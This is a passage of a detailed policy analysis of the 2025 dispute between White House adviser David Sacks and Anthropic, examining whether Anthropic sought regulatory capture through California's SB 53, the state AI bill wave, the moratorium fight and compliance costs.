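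He also replied to Sacks on X, in a friendly thread that thezvi reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic served more than 300,000 business customers, including many startups, and that working with startups had changed its views on regulation. He argued that simple rules would help the whole industry, especially if they included a threshold to protect small companies. He called SB 53 "lightweight" and said it would produce useful evidence for later federal rules. Without sensible rules now, he warned, AI might get the kind of reactive, restrictive rules that he thought had held back nuclear power. He ended by offering to work with Sacks's team.

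The thread dealt with startups and Anthropic's preference for federal rules, but Clark didn't address the charge of fear-mongering. He compared transparency to labeling a product and asked why AI should have no label when food, medicine and aircraft do. He was talking only about labels, but a federal agency must approve a new medicine or airliner before it can reach customers, so these were poor examples to offer a man who suspected Anthropic of wanting to keep competitors out.

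### "Foe of the Trump administration"

On the morning of 15 October, the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee framed the post as part of a story about how the government was treating Anthropic. In *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, Lee (2025) wrote that Sacks had "intensified a frustration that has been building for months". The headline attributed the conflict to Anthropic's principles, much as the company itself might have.

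On 16 October, Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. "Nothing could be further from the truth," he wrote, as quoted by Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use. He said Anthropic had instead made it a strategy "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration", citing the list of grievances that ran from the op-eds to the "feudal warlord" remark.

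His point about Claude is somewhat persuasive. In August, the federal government's purchasing agency, GSA (2025), had announced that all three branches of government could have Claude for $1, and warmly praised the agreement. An administration determined to ruin Anthropic would be unlikely to do that. But the deal came before the September dispute over surveillance and two months before Sacks's post, so it is weak evidence of what officials thought of the company by mid-October.

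The post also changed the accusation. Sacks had said on Tuesday that Anthropic was seeking rules in its own favour, but by Thursday he was saying that it had set out to antagonise the people in charge of federal policy. A company could try to do both by giving up on Washington and concentrating on friendlier state governments, which Sacks may have meant. If so, he would need to show that Anthropic was behind the state bills.

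### Krishnan's broader complaint

Sriram Krishnan, Sacks's colleague at the White House, joined in the same week. He shared one of Sacks's posts and attacked an "AI safety industrial complex". Sacks's own phrase, according to Platformer, was "doomer industrial complex". Krishnan said the AI safety lobby and the effective altruists had traditionally been allies of the left and were angry at having lost influence. He accused them of using their influence in California to try to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country", and warned that too much regulation could hand the field to China.

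Krishnan's longer passages in thezvi's post are more thoughtful. He wrote that safety organisations employed smart people, including friends of his, who did good technical work, but that their range of views was too narrow. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 percent. He also asked why Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the work on AI safety, and similar foundations paid for most of the forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. He imagined somebody in 1997 studying whether Google's search method could help people make biological weapons, and stopping a useful technology because of it.

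Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed with much of this but accepted parts of it. He thought the AI safety field had at times relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of risk, that its forecasters hadn't always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise, and that it had lobbied the Biden administration with some success. thezvi conceded less. He noted that Open Philanthropy had given $863,143 to Arvind Narayanan, one of the sceptics Krishnan wanted safety groups to talk to. He also replied that almost nobody had raised alarms about search engines, whereas a great many people were raising them about AI. The two cases do differ in that way, but the difference doesn't show that the people raising alarms about AI are right.

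Krishnan's complaint is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. Krishnan described believers who had stopped listening to anyone outside their circle, who are Baptists in Yandle's terms, while Sacks described bootleggers. A company may profit from its own convictions or other people's, but evidence that AI safety groups are insular doesn't show that Anthropic was running a commercial scheme. The past events Krishnan complained about also had little to do with Anthropic, as thezvi observed.

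The remark about California is harder to dismiss, because most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters there. A California law on frontier developers therefore applies to most of the American industry. Amodei soon cited the same fact in supporting SB 53. The two men disagreed only about whether one state could legitimately regulate most of the industry while Congress did nothing.

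### Hoffman, Musk and "Woke AI"

Anthropic's best-known defender was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor. He is a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that, as he disclosed, had invested in Anthropic. On 20 October he wrote on X that Anthropic was "one of the good guys". He said the same of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and contrasted them with unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* took this as a dig at Elon Musk's company, xAI.

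Sacks answered that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Musk added, "Indeed." Hoffman replied that Sacks evidently hadn't read the post, and offered a professional conversation about what AI would do to America.

None of this bore on whether Anthropic had sought regulatory capture. Hoffman had a financial interest in the company, and Musk ran a competitor. In April, when asked at a Semafor event about Sacks's role as AI czar, Hoffman had already said that the campaign against "woke AI" was "detrimental to American success" (Capelouto, 2025, *Railing against 'woke AI' hurts American success, Reid Hoffman says*). His support probably made it harder for Anthropic to persuade the White House that it wasn't a Democratic company.

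Sacks also used the "woke" label against Anthropic. He wrote that the real issue was "not research" but the company's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". 404 Media quoted this on 21 October, immediately after the Hoffman exchange, but gave no date for it, so Sacks may have posted it several days earlier. Nothing that 404 Media or Nolan quoted from Hoffman mentions research.

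404 Media understood him to mean Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium and its support for SB 53. If so, the label fits poorly, because SB 53 is about safety protocols, not the political slant of a chatbot's answers. The label would better describe state laws against algorithmic discrimination, but Anthropic would share the blame for those only if it had worked for them. Its opposition to the moratorium helped leave states free to pass such laws, which is a much weaker connection than having an agenda to get them passed.

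### Amodei's statement of 21 October

After staying out of the argument for a week, Amodei published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Without naming Sacks, he said he was correcting "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company's policies.

Amodei started with Anthropic's work with the government. He valued the Pentagon contract at $200 million, without saying that this was the maximum, and noted that Claude was in use at Lawrence Livermore, a national nuclear weapons laboratory. He also cited Anthropic's $1 offer to federal agencies, which Sacks seems to have had in mind when he denied targeting the company. The offer supports both men's arguments because it shows that the company and the government were still doing business.

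Amodei then recalled his meeting with Trump in Pennsylvania and Anthropic's praise for the AI Action Plan, but left out the company's criticisms of the plan. He added that other executives had attended White House events on healthcare and AI education, presumably to answer people who had noticed his own absence from such events. He said the company employed Republicans and Democrats and had former senior Trump officials on its advisory council, but he didn't say who ran its policy team.

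Amodei's account of the moratorium was accurate but incomplete. He wrote that Anthropic had "respectfully disagreed" with a single proposal in the budget bill, and the lopsided Senate vote shows that this position was not unusual. But he neither confirmed nor denied the claim Albergotti's sources made in May that Anthropic was lobbying against the whole bill.

Amodei defended SB 53 by arguing that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He said the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. (Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* calls it a profit threshold, which would exempt even a huge developer if it was losing money.) Anthropic's own revenue was running at $7 billion a year, well above the threshold. Amodei was in effect admitting that Anthropic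 had helped shape the details of the law, which is where Yandle advised people to look for a bootlegger. The exemption favours small companies, though whether it spares them entirely depends on the law's text.

Amodei argued that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This is persuasive about startups that build products on Claude, but less so about those that hope to train their own models and compete with Claude. The theory of raising rivals' costs is about these competitors, and Anthropic could want very few of them while still wanting many startups as customers.

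Opponents of state regulation said it would slow American companies and help China win. Amodei replied that selling China chips it couldn't make for itself was the bigger danger, and he named two Republican senators who agreed, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley. He added that Anthropic was the only frontier company to restrict sales of AI services to companies under Chinese control, and that this cost it significant revenue in the short term. He avoided saying that the administration had allowed the chip sales.

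So Amodei gave no ground on policy. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* reached the same conclusion, but described the post as damage control. 404 Media thought he wanted to calm investors. He may have, but the post spends so long on federal contracts and White House events that it reads more like a message to the government.

The words "regulatory capture" and "fear" don't appear in Amodei's statement. He didn't mention Clark's essay, the "feudal warlord" remark, his own endorsement of Harris, his forecast about entry-level jobs or the limits on surveillance. He replied to the claim that Anthropic's policies were harmful or hostile, but hardly at all to the claim that its warnings were a commercial tactic.

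Amodei began and ended his statement with JD Vance. He quoted the vice president as saying that AI would probably both help and hurt, and that "we should be trying to maximize as much of the good" and minimise the bad. "That perfectly captures our view," Amodei wrote. Nolan read this as using Vance's words against Sacks, and that seems right. Vance outranked Sacks, and in Paris he had voiced the same suspicion of companies that ask for safety rules. If Amodei could show that he agreed with Vance, the dispute would look like a quarrel with one adviser and not with the administration. But the sentence he quoted was vague enough for almost anybody to accept, including Sacks, and it expressed far less alarm than Clark's statement eight days earlier that he was "deeply afraid".

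### Was Claude politically biased?

Amodei addressed political bias in the last part of his statement. Nextgov connects this to the administration's push to rid AI models of "woke" programming, which gave any company selling to the government a reason to respond.

"Some have claimed that Anthropic's models are uniquely politically biased," he wrote, but he said the data contradicted this. He cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which he said found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less biased than models from most of the other major providers. He also cited a Stanford study from May, in which he said users perceived many competitors' models as more biased than Anthropic's.

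Even as Amodei described them, these studies support only a narrow claim. One competitor that did as badly would be enough to refute "uniquely biased", and Claude could lean clearly to the left without being unique if most other models leaned further. Both studies also came out before Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Anthropic was promoting in October. For that model and the smaller Haiku 4.5, he relied on Anthropic's own system cards and said only that they showed "rapid progress" towards neutrality. Citing a conservative think tank was sensible for his audience, since its researchers had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

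He also wrote that no company's model is fully balanced in every reply, that developers are "never fully in control" of what their models produce, and that anybody can pick out examples to make any model look slanted. The warning about examples is fair, and it applies equally to examples that make Claude look neutral. News reports blurred these concessions. Nextgov, for instance, has him saying that Claude produces outputs "with no detectable bias".

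Sacks's charge about "Woke AI" and blue states concerned the laws Anthropic wanted, so this evidence about Claude's answers doesn't address it. But Anthropic evidently thought bias was worth pursuing, and on 13 November it published a blog post about its work on political neutrality. In *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, Roytburg (2025) reported the rating as the company's own claim.

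## Did Anthropic cause the wave of state AI bills?

Sacks called the state legislation a "frenzy", which fairly describes its volume. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for its clients, reports that 1,136 AI bills were introduced in state legislatures during 2025 and 136 were enacted, up from 635 and 99 the year before. MultiState defines AI broadly enough to include self-driving cars and facial recognition. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, kept a narrower list and still found nearly 600 bills and 73 new laws.

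### What the bills were about

No single tracker sorts the bills by every subject that matters here, so the table below combines three counts. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracked 1,033 bills, which *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) breaks down by subject. That paper also gives its own narrower count, made for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, of 210 bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies. The last column comes from MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), written in August, when the firm had counted 1,080 bills. A dash means that the source gives no separate figure.

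| Subject | NCSL, share of 1,033 bills | Gluck and colleagues, share of 210 bills | MultiState, introduced / enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | – | – | 301 / 68 |
| Health care | 13.3% | 8.8% | 83 / 9 |
| Government use of AI | 12.5% | 14.6% | 64 / 13 |
| Hiring and employment | 4.8% | 9.6% | – |
| High-risk automated decisions | – | 11.7% | – |
| Chatbots | – | 3.8% | – |
| AI safety | – | 5.4% | – |
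| Frontier or foundation models | – | 2.9% | – |

About half of the new laws address deepfakes, mostly sexual ones. NCSL had no category for frontier models. In the narrower count, 2.9 percent of the 210 bills is about six. Adding the "AI safety" category, which includes some bills that aren't confined to frontier developers, brings the number to about 17, or 8 percent of the bills that could affect companies and about 1.5 percent of everything MultiState counted.

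Even a more generous estimate leaves few relevant bills. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the bills behind the popular figure of 1,000 in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*. He judged that roughly 40 percent weren't really about AI, and that roughly 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirement on AI developers. He would be surprised if more than about 40 a year mattered for frontier development, which would still be under 4 percent of MultiState's total. Adler was arguing against the moratorium's supporters, which could have led him to count low, but Dean Ball, who had worked on AI in Trump's science office, also thought that only a few dozen of the 1,000 bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

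### Where Anthropic took a position

When Sacks made his accusation, Anthropic's public record on state bills was short:

- **SB 1047 (California, 2024).** This was the predecessor of SB 53. In August 2024 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company wasn't certain.
- **The RAISE Act (New York, 2025).** In June 2025 Clark said that Anthropic had no official position. He worried that the bill was too broad and might put smaller companies at risk.
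- **SB 53 (California, 2025).** Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025.

In December 2025, after Sacks's post, Anthropic welcomed the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it.

All of these bills concern frontier developers, so they belong to the smallest category in the table. Anthropic had clearly endorsed one of the more than 1,100 bills, and it wasn't campaigning for the bills on deepfakes, hiring and health care, which were far more common.

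The dates also contradict Sacks's claim. *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025), published by the law firm Goodwin on 8 July, put the number of state AI bills introduced since January at more than 1,000. Most legislatures had finished for the year by August. An endorsement in September can't have caused the bills introduced that spring.

Public endorsements are an incomplete measure of influence because a company can also talk to legislators privately. Amodei has said that Anthropic proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. Sacks may have known of similar conversations elsewhere, but he never described any.

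Congress's inaction is a simpler explanation for the number of state bills. Chelsea Canada, who works on technology policy at NCSL, told a conference of state technology officials that it was a key driver. PYMNTS reports that she compared the bills to the privacy laws that many states passed when there was no federal standard. This explanation fits the spread of the bills better than Sacks's does. Gluck and colleagues found industry-facing bills in 42 states. Republicans were the main sponsors of about a quarter of the bills introduced but about 41 percent of those enacted, including laws on health care in Texas and mental health chatbots in Utah. Anthropic is unlikely to have written those Republican-sponsored laws, since the White House itself regarded the company as Democratic.

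Laws against algorithmic discrimination seem to fit Sacks's complaint about "Woke AI" best. Colorado passed the model for these laws in 2024, more than a year before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. About a dozen broad bills on the businesses that use AI followed in 2025, but MultiState reports that no state enacted an algorithmic discrimination bill that year. Virginia's bill came closest, but the state's Republican governor vetoed it.

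### Who started the frontier bills

If Anthropic was responsible for anything, it was most likely the frontier bills, so their origins deserve a closer look.

The California bill began with Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. His SB 1047 would have created a state board to oversee frontier developers, set auditing standards and required companies to have safety protocols before training very large models. It passed both chambers in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it that September. Amodei later said he had seen "a good idea at the heart of it" but feared its precise tests would soon be out of date. "We had mixed feelings about it," he said in KQED's *Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

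After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to suggest a better approach. Wiener filed SB 53 early in 2025, before the group had finished. As observers expected, he waited for the group's recommendations before adding safety rules. Its final report, published in June, favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluations, and Wiener rewrote his bill to follow it.

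The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), names Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as its sponsors, which in California means the outside organisations that propose a bill or push for it. The analysis lists Anthropic separately as a supporter, alongside a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups.

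Anthropic did take part in the process, publishing a response to the working group's draft report. Some of the law's content also came from Anthropic's own practices. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning the industry's voluntary safety commitments into law, and Anthropic (2025) wrote in its endorsement that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. But Meta, Google and OpenAI had made such commitments too, so Anthropic shared this influence with its competitors, most of whom didn't want the law.

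Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the State Senate. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* traces the bill's inspiration to Wiener's SB 1047, about which Anthropic had been ambivalent. The New York bill passed the legislature in June, three months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

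Similar bills appeared in Illinois, Rhode Island and Michigan. The Michigan bill is the most awkward for Sacks because its author, Sarah Lightner, was a Republican. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reports that the bill had support from both parties and would require developers to hire outside auditors. SB 53 had dropped a similar requirement by the time Anthropic endorsed it.

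### Would SB 53 have passed anyway?

Probably, although here Sacks has a better argument than the bill counts suggest.

Much of the technology industry opposed SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless legislators amended it. Another trade association called it "overly prescriptive and burdensome", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025).

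When an industry is united, its lobbyists can tell legislators that a rule is unworkable, and few legislators know enough to contradict them. That is much harder once a leading company says it already does what the rule requires. OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* called the endorsement a "rare and major win" for the bill. A company can greatly help a bill in this way without having written any of it. The endorsement also seems to have contributed to Sacks's outburst. eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025), following Bloomberg, described it as a catalyst.

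However, the bill was already doing well. The Senate had passed it by 37 votes to 0 in the spring, but that is weaker evidence than it seems because Wiener hadn't yet added the main safety rules. The Assembly privacy committee's first vote, 10 to 0 in favour, is better evidence because the bill then still included compulsory independent audits from 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million. Later amendments, made to satisfy opponents, removed the audits, cut the penalty to $1 million and narrowed the bill in several other ways.

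The amended text is dated Friday 5 September, and Anthropic endorsed the bill the following Monday. This suggests the company was following the negotiations closely and waited until it liked the result. It may well have influenced the final wording. But the legislature had passed the much stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, so it didn't need Anthropic's approval to pass this bill.

The main obstacle was Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 even though Amodei had told him that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. That is some evidence that Anthropic's opinion didn't decide his choice, though Amodei's letter was hesitant, whereas Anthropic endorsed the 2025 bill. By then Newsom had asked for an expert report, and the bill largely followed it, so a veto would have been difficult to explain. Anthropic's support perhaps made his signature somewhat more likely, and it gave him an answer to anyone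 who said that he was driving AI companies out of the state.

New York offers a rough comparison. The RAISE Act passed the legislature there without Anthropic's endorsement, which shows that a frontier AI bill could get that far in a large state without the company's help. But the version the governor eventually approved closely followed California's SB 53, so whatever Anthropic contributed to the text of SB 53 reached New York too. Anthropic seems to have influenced the content of these laws more than their passage.

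### One state legislating for the country

Sacks could also draw on Krishnan's complaint about people using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country." If one state's law binds the whole industry, a company that helped pass it would have achieved more than a company that backed a hundred other bills, so the number of bills matters little.

Krishnan was right about how such a law works, partly because so many developers are based in California. A transparency law is also especially hard to confine to one state. Once a developer publishes its safety plan, everyone can read it, and the developer will probably run the same safety process for the model it sells in Ohio.

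Later events strengthened his point. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, published in 2026, describes the laws in California and New York and a bill that had just passed the Illinois legislature as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. OpenAI, which had pushed for the moratorium in 2025, now endorsed this framework as the basis for a de facto national standard and called the process "reverse federalism". The Illinois bill also requires independent audits of large developers from 2028, so states that copy a light rule may still add stricter requirements.

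One can fairly object that this is undemocratic, since people in other states don't elect California's legislators. The usual answer is that Congress can override California. Anthropic said it would prefer a federal law, and Sacks also said he wanted federal rules. Clark asked whether Sacks had published any proposal for them, which was a reasonable question in October 2025.

But the argument conflicts with the rest of Sacks's accusation. He complained of a frenzy, and the usual objection to many state laws is that they contradict each other. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that dramatically different frontier laws could create such a patchwork. An article in Lawfare argued that conflicting and costly state rules would undermine American competition with China unless Congress overrode them. If several states copy one law, frontier developers have less to fear from contradictions.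 Sacks could blame Anthropic for helping California set a national rule, but not also for the chaos of a thousand unrelated bills.

### Who defeated the moratorium

The last argument for Sacks is that Anthropic opposed the moratorium, which would have stopped many of these bills at once. On this view, the company shares the blame for the laws on hiring and chatbots whether or not it supported them, because it helped keep the states free to pass them. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* partly supports this argument, attributing Anthropic's "legislative victories" in part to its expensive lobbyists from both parties. The article offers no evidence that those lobbyists changed a vote, and it notes that OpenAI and Google were lobbying on the other side.

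Many people with more influence over Republicans than Anthropic also opposed the moratorium. In May 2025, a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general asked Congress to reject it. In June, 17 Republican governors did the same, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. They were defending their own states' power to legislate and didn't need an AI company to persuade them to do so. In the Senate, the Republican opponents included Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to stop AI from imitating musicians' voices.

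The fight was closer than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the clause, only four Republicans had to join them. Persuading a few senators could therefore have mattered. At the end of June, Blackburn agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, on a version that would last five years and exempt some laws on children and artists. She abandoned the deal a day later and proposed removing the clause altogether. Cruz saw that he had lost and voted to remove it too. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

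The margin can't show that Anthropic's lobbying was irrelevant, so the better evidence is what the decisive people said they wanted. Blackburn talked about children, musicians and conservatives whom technology companies might mistreat, and the governors talked about the rights of states. None of this depended on Anthropic's warnings about catastrophic risk. The moratorium would probably have failed even if Anthropic had kept quiet, but nobody can be sure because a handful of votes decided the matter.

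Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption in late 2025 by attaching it to the annual defence bill, but gave up in December when members of their own party objected. Trump then turned to an executive order against state AI laws, though the order couldn't repeal them by itself. States kept considering AI bills, and Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts more than 1,500 under consideration in 2026.

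By June 2026 the debate in Congress had moved closer to what Anthropic had asked for. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would apply the approach of the state frontier laws nationally and, in return, block certain state laws on AI development for three years. This fits the suspicion that state laws would push Congress towards the national rule Anthropic preferred. That is a plausible account of the frontier bills, but it can't explain the far more numerous bills on deepfakes, health care and employment.

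## Did the laws that Anthropic backed burden startups and protect Anthropic?

SB 53 puts duties on hardly any startups, because it applies only to companies that train extremely large AI models. Amodei said it was written to exempt any company with annual revenue below $500 million, which isn't quite true. The law places some duties on a developer of any size once its model is large enough, according to the enacted text reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

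### What SB 53 requires

The law has a computing threshold and a revenue threshold. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a big corporation can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary.

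| Subject | Every frontier developer must | A large frontier developer must also |
|---|---|---|
| New models | publish a report with each release, giving basic facts such as languages, intended uses and restrictions | summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part |
| Safety plan | – | publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year |
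| Incidents | report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | – |
| Internal use | – | send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally |
| Public statements | avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | avoid materially false statements about whether it follows its plan |
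| Employees | not punish safety staff who report serious dangers | run an anonymous channel for such reports |

"Catastrophic risk" means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a small developer that never published its report would break the law but owe nothing under that clause. An employee could still sue a small developer that punished them for reporting a danger, and the court could make the company pay the employee's lawyers.

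Amodei's description therefore made the law sound less burdensome than it is. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that all frontier developers must publish transparency reports, whatever their revenue. In its analysis, the California Legislature likewise expected incident reports from "any frontier model developer". The error matters little in practice, because a small developer's report contains facts that most companies would publish anyway when they launch a product, and the law accepts a system card in its place. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic described it more carefully, as exempting smaller companies from "unnecessary regulatory burdens".

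### Which companies it covers

The law creates no public register of frontier developers, so outsiders have to estimate who they are. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) wrote that only a few models had reached the computing threshold by 2025, and cited a projection of about ten by 2026.

That projection came from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power companies use to train their models. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest training run it knows of. For Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, it gives 1.5 × 10^26 but calls the figure speculative, with a range that goes as low as half the threshold. It thinks OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may be of similar size. So in 2025 xAI was almost certainly above the threshold, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably were. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech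 Opposition*, an article on the endorsement, also named Google among the labs the bill would bind. Meta probably belongs on the list too, because its revenue is far more than $500 million and the law counts a company once it starts a large enough training run.

The same five companies were the main ones in 2026. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia may also belong with them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists all three among twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025. But a company can publish a policy without having trained a model above the line.

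### What compliance costs

Suppose, for illustration, that the full set of duties costs a company $2 million a year and the lighter duties on small frontier developers cost $100,000. The table shows these costs as a share of revenue. The last row uses $65 billion, the annual revenue Anthropic was on course for by August 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*.

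| Company | Annual revenue | Cost if everyone had the full duties | Cost under SB 53's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup that builds on other companies' models | $10 million | 20% | 0 |
| Startup that trains a frontier model | $10 million | 20% | 1% |
| Developer just over the revenue line | $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | $7 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | $65 billion | 0.003% | 0.003% |

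The ordinary startup pays nothing because of the exemptions. Without them, Sacks would have a strong case, because the cost would take about a fifth of the startup's revenue, roughly 700 times the share it would take of Anthropic's in October 2025, and few companies can give up that much. A developer just over the revenue threshold still pays about 0.4 percent of its revenue. That is about 14 times the share Anthropic paid in 2025, and the gap has widened as Anthropic has grown, but a cost of that size is unlikely to decide whether a company survives.

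The closest published estimate to compare with the $2 million figure comes from Rinehart (2025), *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. He estimated that complying with New York's RAISE bill would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest figure would be about $560,000 in the first year. Rinehart opposed the bill, so he had no reason to understate the hours, and the draft he examined was stricter than SB 53 and required regular outside audits.

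But his method was weak. He asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the hours, and their answers varied widely. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, where he had used the technique before, calls compliance-cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". None of the covered companies seems to have published what it has spent on SB 53 since January 2026. The real figure could exceed $2 million for a developer that had never tested its models for catastrophic risk, because hiring people to do the testing costs far more than writing it up. But the law lets each developer choose its own tests, so none has to build a testing programme as large as Anthropic's.

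### Did the law raise rivals' costs?

SB 53 largely spares small companies, so if Anthropic gained from raising its rivals' costs, those rivals would have to be mainly its large competitors.

The companies most likely to suffer are those that had been disclosing less, usually taken to mean Meta and xAI. But METR's list shows that both had published safety policies before the law took effect. It is less clear how seriously companies took these policies. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI regulation, tracked promises that companies had made at that summit. In some cases it couldn't establish how far a company had put its published policy into practice.

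Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that by July 2026 all five main developers, including Meta and xAI, had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it said the frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. So the law may have pushed Meta and xAI to publish more, though EU rules were also pushing them to, and it didn't make them match Anthropic. The law requires a developer to describe how it approaches ten topics, such as cybersecurity and outside evaluation, and then to do what it has described, so a competitor that wants to spend little can write a modest plan.

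The cost is also mostly fixed, so it gives Meta no reason to raise prices or serve fewer people, and a few million dollars won't drive Meta out of the market. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company was "pleased" with the new law, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. Companies rarely welcome a law that seriously handicaps them, although neither had much to gain by complaining once the governor had signed it.

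A better argument for Sacks is that SB 53 turned Anthropic's existing practice into law. In a KQED interview about the bill, Amodei said that Anthropic "actually already does" the safety testing and disclosure that the bill required. Anthropic's extra cost was therefore close to zero, while a competitor that had done less had to catch up. Anthropic also gave a competitive reason for its endorsement. It said that without the law, labs might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field".

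An economist could fairly call this raising rivals' costs. One could also say that it stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones, which is the purpose of most safety rules. Which description fits better depends on whether the disclosures benefit the public, not on how much compliance costs. The laws may even hurt Anthropic commercially in some ways, because customers who care about safety have less reason to prefer it once every large developer has to publish a plan.

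The law restricts Anthropic too, though less than one might expect. In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its new Frontier Compliance Framework drew heavily on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had followed since 2023, and Anthropic said the law would ensure that companies couldn't quietly abandon such commitments. But it kept the older policy as a separate, voluntary document. California can penalise Anthropic for breaking the framework, but not for breaking the voluntary policy alone. Competitors can also keep a separate voluntary policy, so this gives Anthropic no advantage over them.

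Companies approaching the thresholds could still come under the laws. In July 2026 Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED of the revenue threshold that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED disagreed, noting that building a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars and that a handful of promising startups could soon qualify. More companies will cross the computing threshold every year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer whose largest model used a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 17 months. Epoch AI has warned that a computing threshold will cover a large number of models unless it rises over time.

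Under SB 53, a new lab that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue has only the lighter duties. It takes on the rest after a year in which it earns more than $500 million. Critics have yet to identify a startup that dropped a model or scaled back its plans because of the law.

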